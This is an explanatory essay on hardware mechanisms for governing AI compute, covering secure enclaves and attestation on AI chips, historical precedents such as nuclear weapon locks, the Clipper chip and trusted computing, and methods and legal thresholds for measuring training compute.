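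The security of an enclave also depends on nobody being able to get inside the chip. Hynes and colleagues assumed an attacker who could read the computer's main memory, feed false data to the enclave and interrupt it at any moment, but could not observe the inside of the processor. An attacker who extracted the attestation key from the processor could sign a false certificate that would still pass verification.

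An attacker can sometimes learn secrets without opening the processor, by observing how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. These leaks are called side channels, and SGX did not prevent them. A program can avoid some of them by doing the same work whatever the data, as Hynes and colleagues tried to do.

Costan and Devadas concluded that a careful developer could not "in good conscience" rely on SGX for this kind of work. Ansari calls SGX's later history "cautionary" and lists weaknesses that researchers went on to find. Brundage and colleagues knew of some of these weaknesses but thought enclaves were still worth having, because an attacker would have to go to relatively extreme lengths to defeat one, and because a clear list of assumptions shows defenders where to concentrate.

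### Section 4.1 of the 2020 report

The 2020 report discusses secure hardware mainly in section 4.1, which opens with the lack of secure enclaves on machine learning chips. Enclaves existed only on general-purpose chips, such as the processors in laptops and the iPhone, which keeps its face recognition data in an enclave. But developers were increasingly running machine learning on specialised chips that had no enclaves, such as Google's TPU.

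They acknowledged that researchers had already run machine learning in enclaves, though with some loss of speed, and gave an example in a footnote. Hynes and colleagues had used their system, Myelin, to train the image-recognition network ResNet-32 inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 minutes without protection, and the network's final accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%.

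Enclaves seem to add little overhead on these figures, but the test did not isolate their effect. Myelin also used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals very little about any one training example. In a separate test without the noise, Hynes and colleagues got 92.4% accuracy, the same as the unprotected network, so the noise accounts for the lost accuracy. That run also took 11.4 minutes per pass, less than the unprotected network took, which suggests that the timings partly reflect how efficiently Myelin's software did the arithmetic.

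Hynes and colleagues ran all their tests on an Intel Xeon E5-2690 v4, whose generation did not have SGX. They may therefore have used a simulated enclave, which would leave out the overhead of encrypting memory. ResNet-32 is also far smaller than GPT-3, with fewer than half a million weights compared with 175 billion.

*Citadel* reported a much larger slowdown. Its test used a version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, that other researchers had adapted to run inside SGX. Training a small image network in batches of 256 pictures took about 17 times as long as it did outside the enclave. Early SGX processors had only about 128 megabytes of protected memory, and when a program needed more, the processor had to keep encrypting data and moving it in and out. Myelin had avoided this by including only the operations that a particular network needed. Its own supporting code was about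 1,500 lines long, while a general-purpose mathematics library would have added more than 100,000. Careful programming could not fit a large language model into 128 megabytes, so big models needed a different kind of enclave.

Brundage and colleagues saw two obstacles to building secure enclaves into AI chips, one of which was cost. A maker of specialised chips would have to pay for new security work in every generation and spread that cost over the chips it sold. If the work cost $20 million, a company selling a million chips would need to add $20 to the price of each, but a company selling 20,000 would need to add $1,000. Many makers of AI chips were small compared with Intel or Nvidia, and they often released new designs.

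The other obstacle was that enclaves might not suit AI chips, which have different layouts from ordinary processors and use their space differently. Users of AI chips may also have different priorities, such as protecting customers' data above everything else. The report therefore allowed for some other security feature in place of an enclave. It also suggested that a secure processor might hand the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected AI chip while keeping the data private, an approach some researchers had already tried.

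*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), which presents a prototype enclave built into a GPU, suggests that the redesign might not have to be very large, at least for GPUs. The main weakness it identifies is the driver, the software on the host computer that controls the GPU. The driver decides which program can use which part of the GPU's memory, so anyone who controls the driver can read all of it. Graviton moves that decision into the GPU's command processor, the circuit that receives instructions from outside. The driver can still request memory, but the command processor tracks who owns each part and blocks any request that would give a protected program's memory to anyone else.

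Graviton, designed by Volos and colleagues, did not require changes to the cores that do the arithmetic or the circuits that manage memory, because a server GPU's memory is in the same sealed package as its cores. The researchers judged it extremely difficult for an attacker to tap the connections between them, so they did not encrypt that memory. Encrypting data as it entered and left the GPU caused most of the 17% to 33% slowdown on a set of machine-learning programs. They ran the test on ordinary Nvidia Titan GPUs and imitated the new circuits in software, so it gives a fair idea of how much Graviton would slow programs but does not show that a finished chip would be secure.

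### Keeping a model on one chip

Brundage and colleagues thought it particularly promising that a chip with security features designed for machine learning, together with remote attestation, might be able to guarantee that a model would never leave it. They did not explain how, but attestation and enclaves suggest a way. The chip would create a pair of keys and publish the public one. The developer would check by attestation that the chip's firmware had no function for exporting weights, then encrypt the weights so that only that chip could decrypt them. People could send questions to the model and receive answers, but a thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it.

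*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had described a similar idea two years earlier. The 2020 report presented the guarantee as a building block for more complicated privacy and security policies. The guarantee could also help a regulator, because knowing which chips held a model would reveal roughly how many copies could run at once.

Large models make this difficult, because developers split them across many chips and save copies of the weights in case a machine fails. A practical version would have to let a model move within a group of approved chips, with each chip checking the next before sending it anything.

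Google's Project Oak applied this principle to personal data. The 2020 report, which had four authors from Google Research, described it in an appendix. Oak attaches a policy to each piece of data, setting out who may use it and for what. The data stays in enclaves. Before one enclave passes data to another, it uses attestation to check that the receiver will obey the policy and make the same check before passing the data on. Data can leave the enclaves only in encrypted form or in ways the policy allows, such as after software has removed enough detail to make it anonymous.

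Google published Oak's source code so that outsiders could check that it enforced policies as claimed. An enclave can then attest that it is running the program built from that code. Publishing the code helps because an attested hash is useful only to someone who knows what the software behind it does. Google's long-term aim was to prove mathematically that the system behaves as intended, down to the hardware.

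According to the appendix, Oak gives no privacy by default, because the policy attached to the data might allow anybody to see it. Oak also cannot enforce some rules, such as a condition that people use data only for non-commercial purposes, because an enclave cannot detect why somebody wants an answer. Regulators would have the same problem enforcing a rule against military use of a model.

Brundage and colleagues recommended that companies and universities cooperate on security features for AI chips, or else agree on good practice for using secure hardware. They did not address chipmakers separately, set a date or propose government requirements. One author worked at Intel, but none worked at Nvidia, the company whose decision would matter most.

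### Confidential computing on data-centre GPUs

Nvidia built an enclave into its 2022 H100 chip and calls the feature confidential computing. It is very close to what section 4.1 of the 2020 report recommended, but the report probably had little influence on it, since chips take years to design and cloud customers wanted to protect their data.

Ansari, drawing on work by the research organisation RAND, describes the main parts. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware with a valid signature. It can also produce a signed attestation report, which a secure area on the server's main processor verifies. With recent Intel processors, this area is a whole virtual machine that Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates from the rest of the server. The main processor and the GPU then encrypt everything they send each other.

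TDX partly reverses the earlier trend towards protecting as little code as possible. A virtual machine contains a complete operating system, so it has more code to attest to, and more that could be faulty, than an SGX enclave. But developers can run large existing programs in it with few changes. Ansari considers TDX more useful than SGX for governance because it could, in principle, isolate a whole training program.

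Early measurements of confidential computing's performance penalty were encouraging. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on H100-generation chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a single H100 rented from Google's cloud service and found a larger penalty. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with eight B200s, from Nvidia's next generation, and switched the protection on and off while keeping everything else the same.

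| Test | Chips | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 generation | Answering typical queries | Under 7%, and almost nothing for large models and long texts |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Running a model with 7 billion weights | 15% less text per second; first word 22% later |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Running a model with 30 billion weights | 17% less text per second; first word 28% later |
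| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Running a model on standard software | 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | Running a model on adjusted software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Running a model on adjusted software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |

Wang and colleagues report losses in text per second of 17.7% and 21.1%. Their figures differ from those in the table because they divide the drop in speed by the slower speed, while the table uses the unprotected speed. They advise anyone planning a similar service to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity.

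These results vary because encryption slows communication with the GPU but not the arithmetic inside it. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the main processor to the GPU took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. To measure the effect on a language model, they wrote a test program that sent the GPU about 181 instructions for each step of text generation. Each step took 2.4 times as long with protection, but only 4% longer when they bundled all the instructions into one package. The standard software sends many small instructions, and each one is delayed.

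Training is harder to speed up this way because the GPUs have to exchange their adjustments to the weights, and the protected mode encrypts that traffic too. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10% to 13% slowdown to this encryption. It would make a hundred-day training run roughly ten to fifteen days longer. That delay would be serious for a company racing its competitors, though probably bearable if every competitor faced it.

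Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They assumed the system was secure and measured only its speed. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test training across more than one server.

The number of servers matters because the largest training runs use thousands of them. The H100 had special circuits for encrypting traffic to the main processor but not for the fast links between GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues, whose 2025 paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop, therefore listed enclaves covering many GPUs as an open research question. In April 2026, Ansari still called the lack of support for multiple GPUs the "central limitation" of the technology. Asad and Grunseid's tests, published two months later, show that Nvidia has solved this inside a single eight-GPU server, because the B200 encrypts those links as well. They expect communication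 between servers to be harder. For now, confidential computing is much better suited to helping a regulator check a safety test or a modest training run than a leading model's entire training.

Confidential mode could also hinder monitoring. Asad and Grunseid report that it largely disables Nvidia's tools for examining GPU activity, so that nobody can use them to spy on protected data. The H100's performance counters, which people have suggested adapting to measure training, raise the same privacy problem. A meter for regulators would need its own channel for sending readings out of the protected area, and the customer would want to know exactly what those readings revealed.

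### When the owner is the party under inspection

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly broken the protections of commercial enclaves. This is worrying but often tolerable for the customers that confidential computing was designed for. A hospital that rents a protected GPU is mainly guarding against hackers or a dishonest employee at the cloud company. The company guards its buildings, and it would lose a lot of business if its customers discovered that it had tampered with their machines.

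In on-chip governance, the party under inspection is usually the chips' owner. A company that wants to hide a training run controls the building, can open a server without anyone else knowing, can experiment on as many chips as it can afford to break, and may have a government's help. CNAS warned that companies do not usually design commercial hardware to withstand such an attacker, and that warning is much more serious here than for the hospital. Section 4.1 hardly touched on this because it dealt mostly with developers protecting their own models and data from other people.

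If a chip's owner extracted its attestation key, a program on any computer could produce reports that seemed to come from the chip while the real chip trained a forbidden model. Hiding a large training run this way would probably require keys from many chips, since a verifier would expect a separate report from each one. This would be expensive if every extraction took weeks of laboratory work, but much cheaper if the owner found a method that was easy to repeat. A manufacturer can cancel a key it knows is stolen, but the owner has a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

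Ansari describes the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state as "substantial but narrowing", and argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. Someone has to check for that evidence, so this approach still needs the inspectors that attestation might have replaced.

Even perfect attestation would cover only the chips the owner presented. A company with 10,000 chips could attest to approved software on 8,000 of them and train something else on the rest. O'Gara and colleagues warn of selective reporting like this and argue that a verifier needs to know which chips a training run used. Attestation cannot provide a list of all the chips a company owns, so a regulator would also need sales records or inspections.

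AI chips stay in use for years, and Ansari notes that encryption built into their circuits cannot be updated like software. If mathematicians found a way to break it, the chips would have to be replaced. A treaty that depended on the chips' signatures would be at risk until then.

Two governments would also have to agree on whose keys to trust. If China accepted attestation reports from Nvidia's chips, it would be relying on an American company never to certify a false key, even under pressure from the American government. The United States would face the same problem with chips from Huawei.

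## Earlier chips that restricted what their owners could do

A chip with remote attestation will run any program its owner loads, but it can produce a signed report of what it ran. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues called for such hardware to help developers prove their claims. Some later proposals, including offline licensing, called for hardware that would not work without permission. Governments and companies had been building machines like that for decades, and in each case someone other than the user controlled the permission.

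### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied air bases in Europe, and US law required Americans to stay in control of them. An inspection team visiting Germany and Turkey found aircraft on the runway with working nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only American control was a lone sentry with a carbine. When the team asked a sentry at the German base how he would stop a pilot who took off without orders, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

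In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, later called permissive action links, for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those held by American forces (*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). He attached a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who put the cost at $23.4 million and expected the work to finish by August 1964.

Aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles were locked with an electromechanical switch that kept them inoperable until somebody entered the right code. Bombs that were hard to refit had an ordinary combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

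Wiesner pointed out that a lock might have several purposes, some much harder to achieve than others. Stopping one deranged person was the easiest, stopping American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis was harder, and making a weapon useless to a group or country that had seized it was the hardest. He thought the available hardware would probably stop the lone individual and would deter the troops, but could not fully protect a stolen weapon unless engineers found a way to make the weapon destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. Smuggled AI chips pose the same problem. In 1961, engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and worked on making the weapon unusable after tampering. Some later locks permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

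Wiesner did not settle who should know the unlock codes. Keeping them at a distant headquarters would tighten control, but the weapon would be useless if the message with the codes did not get through. If the American officer guarding the weapon had them, it would be as ready as before and as weakly controlled. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, the Air Force for years set the unlock codes for missiles in the United States to eight zeros so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

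In 1974 the US defence secretary learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had no coded lock, and the armed forces took another two years to finish installing the locks. The United States still uses them. Its allies had little reason to complain because the weapons belonged to the United States, whereas a lock on an AI chip could restrict something the buyer had paid for.

### The Clipper chip

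In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that the National Security Agency had designed. Every chip had its own secret key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury would each keep half of a copy of the key. Police with legal authority to tap a phone could collect both halves and decrypt the calls.

At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only holders of the chip's own key could recover it. The chip at the other end checked this block and would not decrypt the conversation if the block was missing or invalid. In effect, owners could use the phones for encrypted calls only if the government had a means of decrypting them.

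In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the Clipper chip's encryption while making the block of data meant to give police access useless. Low demand was already a bigger problem. Few people outside the government bought a Clipper phone, because free software offered encryption without a government key and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that American officials could listen to. Officials had dropped the plan by 1996.

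The objection to Clipper's central store of keys also applies to offline licences for AI chips, because whoever stole the key that signs the licences could issue them to anyone. The privacy objection does not carry over directly, since an offline licence would not expose anybody's data.

### The trusted-computing dispute

The trusted platform module came from an alliance that Microsoft, Intel, IBM and others formed in 1999 and replaced with the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. In June 2002 Microsoft announced a more ambitious plan, code-named Palladium, for the next version of Windows. Programs that used it would run in memory that even the operating system could not read. Their keyboard input and screen output would be protected, and they could store data that only approved programs could open. They could also use remote attestation to prove to a distant computer that nobody had altered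 them.

Much of the companies' case concerned malware. An ordinary PC kept the keys to its encrypted files on the same disk as the files, so an intruder could copy both. Critics accepted that this was a real weakness. Seth Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave the example of SirCam, a worm that emailed people's private documents to strangers. With the new storage, the strangers could not have read them.

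Microsoft (2003) admitted that the plan would not stop viruses or spam by itself, because ordinary Windows would keep running beside the protected programs. But an antivirus program could use it to make sure that no virus had corrupted the antivirus program itself. Microsoft also argued that the plan could protect medical, financial and company records on machines that the records' owner did not control.

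In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, objected that control of a PC would pass from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it. A law firm that had received protected documents from a thousand clients would need permission from each of them to move its files to another word processor. If a court ordered a document removed, PCs everywhere would delete it. Owners could switch the system off, but they would then lose the keys to their own files. At a meeting in Berlin, Anderson imagined an American president in 2010 with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off all the PCs there. He said this might be an exaggeration, but only a slight one.

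Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, preferred to call trusted computing "treacherous computing". In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he predicted that programs would keep downloading new rules from the internet, and that some functions would stop working if the owner blocked the downloads. He also imagined an employee whose boss emails an order to shred the company's audit documents. The employee could forward the email to a reporter, but the reporter's computer would not display it.

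David Safford replied to an earlier version of Anderson's text in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). Safford worked at IBM but wrote in his own name. He accused the critics of conflating the security chip, Palladium, and the copy protection that film and music companies wanted. He disliked copy protection too, but thought that condemning the chip for making it possible was like banning encryption because terrorists can use it. The chip only answered requests and could not decide what ran on the computer. Its specification contained no blacklist, and on IBM's machines it was a small board that the owner could unplug.

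Safford was right about the chip. Anderson had written that it took charge when the PC started, but his August 2003 version described it as a passive monitor. He presented this as a change in the design rather than a correction.

Microsoft answered the wider charge by saying that owners would decide whether to turn the system on and which programs could use it. It said it firmly opposed building "policing functions" into PCs, and it promised to let outsiders review the source code of the core software. Microsoft acknowledged that somebody could write a program that required a signed licence to run, but it did not see this as a problem because the restriction would apply only to that program.

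Critics argued that owners could lose control of their computers even if Microsoft did nothing to restrict them. If banks, film companies and employers all demanded proof that a person was running approved software, the right to refuse would be worth very little. Schoen traced this problem to attestation. In 2003, some banks claimed that their websites required Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. With attestation, owners could still refuse to report what software they were running, but they could not misreport it. Schoen thought owners benefited from being able to give false reports, because this stopped powerful companies from dictating what software they ran.

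Schoen proposed a change called Owner Override, which would let someone sitting at the computer make it attest to software it was not running. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. Schoen accepted that, with the override, players could still cheat in online games and nobody could control what happened to data they sent to an adversary's computer.

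On-chip governance requires reports that the chip's owner cannot falsify, and Owner Override would let the owner falsify them. An AI chip with the override would still protect its owner from hackers, but a regulator or treaty partner could not trust its reports. Designers therefore cannot adopt Schoen's compromise and have to answer the original objection another way, for example by limiting what the chip reports or who can change its rules.

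Directions on Microsoft (2004), from a firm that analyses Microsoft's products, reported that the company was redesigning Palladium. Software companies had not wanted to rewrite their programs for it, and the next version of Windows kept little of it beyond disk encryption. It is hard to say how much the public criticism contributed to this outcome. In a postscript dated 2015, Stallman called the trusted platform modules in PCs a total failure for copy protection and said they were not dangerous. He reversed this in 2022 because newer modules supported remote attestation.

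### Locked consoles and phones

Games consoles had restricted their owners long before Palladium. The Nintendo Entertainment System, which went on sale in the United States in 1985, contained a chip that checked for a matching chip in each game cartridge. If it found none, the console kept restarting. Nintendo held the chips' shared secret, so it could decide which companies published games for the console. Some publishers sold cartridges without permission, and Nintendo won a court order against one of them, Atari Games. Later consoles also checked for approved software. Anderson cited Sony's PlayStation 2 and Microsoft's Xbox, along with printers that rejected other companies' ink cartridges, as signs of what PCs would become.

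Phones eventually restricted their owners much more than PCs did. Apple holds the keys that approve software for the iPhone, and the phone cannot run an operating system or application without a valid signature. Some owners have removed this restriction, a practice American regulators made lawful in 2010, but Apple has kept fixing the security flaws they used. Since 2024, EU law has forced Apple to allow other companies' app stores in Europe, although Apple still checks the apps they sell.

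In a 2022 postscript, Stallman describes a case very close to Schoen's example of the banks. Google offers a service that checks whether an Android phone is running an official version of the system. Some banking apps rely on it and will not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Owners are free to install GrapheneOS, as Microsoft and its partners had said they would be, but may lose access to their bank's app if they do.

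Customers have tolerated these locks, unlike Clipper, probably because the locks also benefit them. Apple's keeps out malicious apps and makes a stolen phone harder to use. An AI chip that stopped working without a licence would benefit its buyer much less, unless a government gave something in return, such as permission to buy the chip.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid out coins for doing large numbers of calculations. That February Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, whose software looked for the pattern of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half, while games ran at full speed. The card also checked that its firmware and driver were genuine, and Nvidia held the signing keys, so owners could not simply install an altered version.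 Nvidia had a commercial motive as well, since it had begun selling separate cards to miners.

Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver without the limit. Nvidia added a revised limit to other cards that spring, but by May 2022 miners had software that restored full mining speed. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

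Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining is the closest precedent for AI chips because it restricted a particular use of a general-purpose GPU after sale. Mining was unusually easy to target because it used one published algorithm, which miners could not change without ceasing to earn coins. AI training has no such fixed pattern, since developers can train a model in many ways. Even so, Nvidia's limit lasted little more than a year against miners, who had far fewer resources than a government.

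### The same dispute over AI chips

Before 2023, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Heim, and Scharre and Lamberth all came close to proposing a chip that blocks unlicensed work, but none described one that would check for a licence.

Later authors have tended to choose precedents that suit their case. CNAS, which favours on-chip mechanisms, contrasts the iPhone and anti-cheating modules with Clipper. It also mentions chip companies that sell operating licences and can use them to switch off certain features remotely. Nora Ammann and Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, cite the iPhone's secure enclave and the enclosures that protect some cryptographic chips from tampering. They compare computing power with uranium but do not mention the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which are a closer match for the refusing chip they propose.

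Opponents of on-chip AI controls cite Clipper and copy protection. Jai Vipra's 2024 article *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* applies much of Anderson's argument about software companies to governments. The most advanced AI chips all depend on American technology, so the United States could impose controls worldwide by making them a condition of export. Vipra expects governments to find further uses for such controls once they exist, as police forces have done with facial recognition. Other countries also could not check whether the United States was making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping a backdoor into everyone else's.

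CNAS had argued that on-chip mechanisms could make new international agreements possible by giving each side a reliable way to check on the other. Vipra disagrees, arguing that countries need some trust before they will sign an agreement, and that controls one country imposes on the rest will reduce that trust. Vipra calls on policymakers to resist the controls altogether, rather than wait for a treaty and then install them.

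Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledge that control by one country would be a serious flaw. In their design, a chip would accept new rules only after a quorum of authorised parties approved them, perhaps through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chip would enforce the rules itself without reporting to anyone, and the design would be public.

A quorum would take away Anderson's red button, since no single president could change the rules. But its effect would depend on how many votes a change required. If five of seven governments could approve a change and five were American allies, China would gain very little from having a vote. If each government had a veto, any one of them could block an update needed to cover a new harmful technique. A quorum would also control only rule changes, so buyers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Schoen had warned in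 2003 that a manufacturer might secretly depart from its published design.

In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that they did. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* against building backdoors or kill switches into any chip. He used the Clipper chip as his historical example and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

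Reber's argument is strongest against a secret remote switch, because a hacker might also learn to operate it. It is weaker against an offline licence, which needs no remote command and which the buyer would know about but could not remove. Reber contrasts kill switches with optional software that the user controls. He does not mention the mining limit, which Nvidia had announced openly but owners could not turn off.

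American legislators seem to have taken some of this into account. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying chips' locations, stress that it covers only data-centre chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that prohibits features able to disable a chip without due process. This presumably means American due process, which may not reassure buyers in China or Europe.

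## Measuring computing power and sharing it with outside researchers

Nvidia's mining limit depended on recognising what a chip was doing. Most AI regulators have wanted simpler information, namely how much computing power a developer has used. In 2020 there was no agreed way to measure this, a problem Brundage and colleagues described in section 4.2 of their report.

Researchers already voluntarily published compute figures for their models so that others could compare or repeat the work, but they did not all count operations the same way. For example, a chip usually does a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, which some researchers count as one operation and others as two.

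Brundage and colleagues named three further complications:

- *Mixed precision.* Chips can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits or 8. Shorter formats are less exact but faster, and developers often use several in one training run. An 8-bit multiplication needs much less circuitry than a 64-bit one, so a plain count treats very different amounts of work as equal.
- *Mixed hardware.* One project may use several types of chip, with different speeds.
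- *Pretrained models.* Many projects start from a model that somebody has already trained. If a company spends 10²³ operations refining a model that cost 10²⁵, it could defend either figure.

### One project, counted in full

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recommended a pilot in which at least one AI laboratory would measure the computing power used in a single project in as much detail as it could, then report on whether others could do the same. It argued that a standard might be workable because computing was increasingly moving to very large cloud data centres, where a few companies could set practices for much of the industry.

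An auditor could use such figures to look for work that a developer had not reported. Suppose a developer with 10,000 H100s says a project took 10²⁴ operations over a month. At 40% of full speed, those chips could have done about 10²⁵ operations in that time, so the project would have used only about a tenth of the available computing. This would not prove that the company was hiding anything, because chips also answer customers' queries, run experiments and sit idle, but the auditor could ask how the rest was used. The report added that employees could use the same accounts to check that their company was acting responsibly.

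Brundage and colleagues did not call for compulsory reporting on this scale. Detailed accounting costs money, they were unsure how to judge whether it worked, and a method that suited a simple project might fail on one built from several pretrained models. They also left open who should see the results, since companies have commercial secrets and government laboratories have security concerns. They suggested that independent auditors might read the accounts on the public's behalf.

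Developers mostly became more secretive instead. When OpenAI, Brundage's employer, released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. *Please Report Your Compute*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, urged researchers to publish their compute figures routinely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, still described such reporting as unusual. It cited parts of Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models as an example of good documentation, though Meta had left out full details of the training data and the timetable.

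### Two ways to estimate training compute

Outsiders have had to work out many of the figures themselves, using two methods that Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* traces to a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI.

One method starts from the model. In training, the developer first runs a piece of data forward through the network to get an answer. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this costs about two operations per weight. The developer then works backwards through the network to find how to adjust each weight, which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of a word:

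training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 3.8 billion weights that trains on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For the largest Llama 3.1 model it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, while Erben and colleagues got 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a fuller calculation.

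A bigger error can come from counting the wrong weights. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The lower figure is correct, but an outsider can calculate it only if the developer explains how the model works.

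The other method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and it is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the total is

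1,000 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI used this method for ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI had said only that training took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because a large company was likely to have used the faster format, and 30% utilisation. These assumptions gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

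Both assumptions greatly affect the result. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. Halving the number of bits used for each number typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The table applies these ranges to the same 1,000 chips and 30 days, assuming a 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵.

| Number format | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
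| 32-bit | 2.6 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²³ | 7.8 × 10²³ |
| 16-bit | 5.2 × 10²³ | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |

The largest figure is twelve times the smallest. An outsider who knows only how many chips a company used, and for how long, cannot tell which figure is right. The company can make a much more accurate estimate, but even its own engineers do not get an exact count. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that profilers, the software tools that count a model's operations, can miss some kinds of operation.

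The two methods give similar answers when a developer discloses everything, but their results can differ by up to a factor of two when analysts have to guess some inputs. Erben and colleagues preferred the chip-based method for regulation because a developer can report chips and hours without revealing the design of its model. They advised regulators to accept averages instead of a log for every chip, because something fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips and the individual logs would be unmanageable.

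### Reporting thresholds

The US order of October 2023 was the first to make such estimates a legal duty, with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take 100 days on about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Owners also had to report clusters that could reach 10²⁰ operations per second, the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10²⁶ figure in a law on advanced AI that September.

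The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so about 2,900 H100s would reach it in the same time. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold could pose a "systemic risk", and requires the model's developer to assess the dangers and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to guidelines on the AI Act, explains how to count training compute. Developers may use either method if the result is, in their best judgement, within 30% of the true figure, and they must record their assumptions. A developer could follow the guidance and estimate 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith, but actually have used 1.1 × 10²⁵.

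The Commission counts every operation the same, whatever its number format, so it makes no adjustment for mixed-precision training. This makes sense because Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit numbers is only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The regulator wants a rough guide to the model's abilities, and the amount of circuitry involved matters much less for that.

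If a developer builds on existing weights, the operations that produced those weights count toward the total. So do the operations used to generate private training data with another model, including data the developer discards. Developers can leave out safety tests, exploratory research, and the training of a "parent" model whose knowledge they transfer to a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

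Because of the last exclusion, a company could train a very large model for its own use and sell a smaller one that learned from it, and only the smaller model's training would count towards the threshold. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists distillation among several ways around compute thresholds. Others include starting with a small model and enlarging it later, and having the finished model do more computing each time it answers a question.

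The exclusions also weaken the auditor's check from 2020. A company can follow the EU's rules and still leave most of its chip time out of the total, because the rules exclude experiments, tests and serving customers. To find a hidden training run, the auditor would also need an account of the excluded work. Brundage and colleagues stopped short of demanding such comprehensive accounting.

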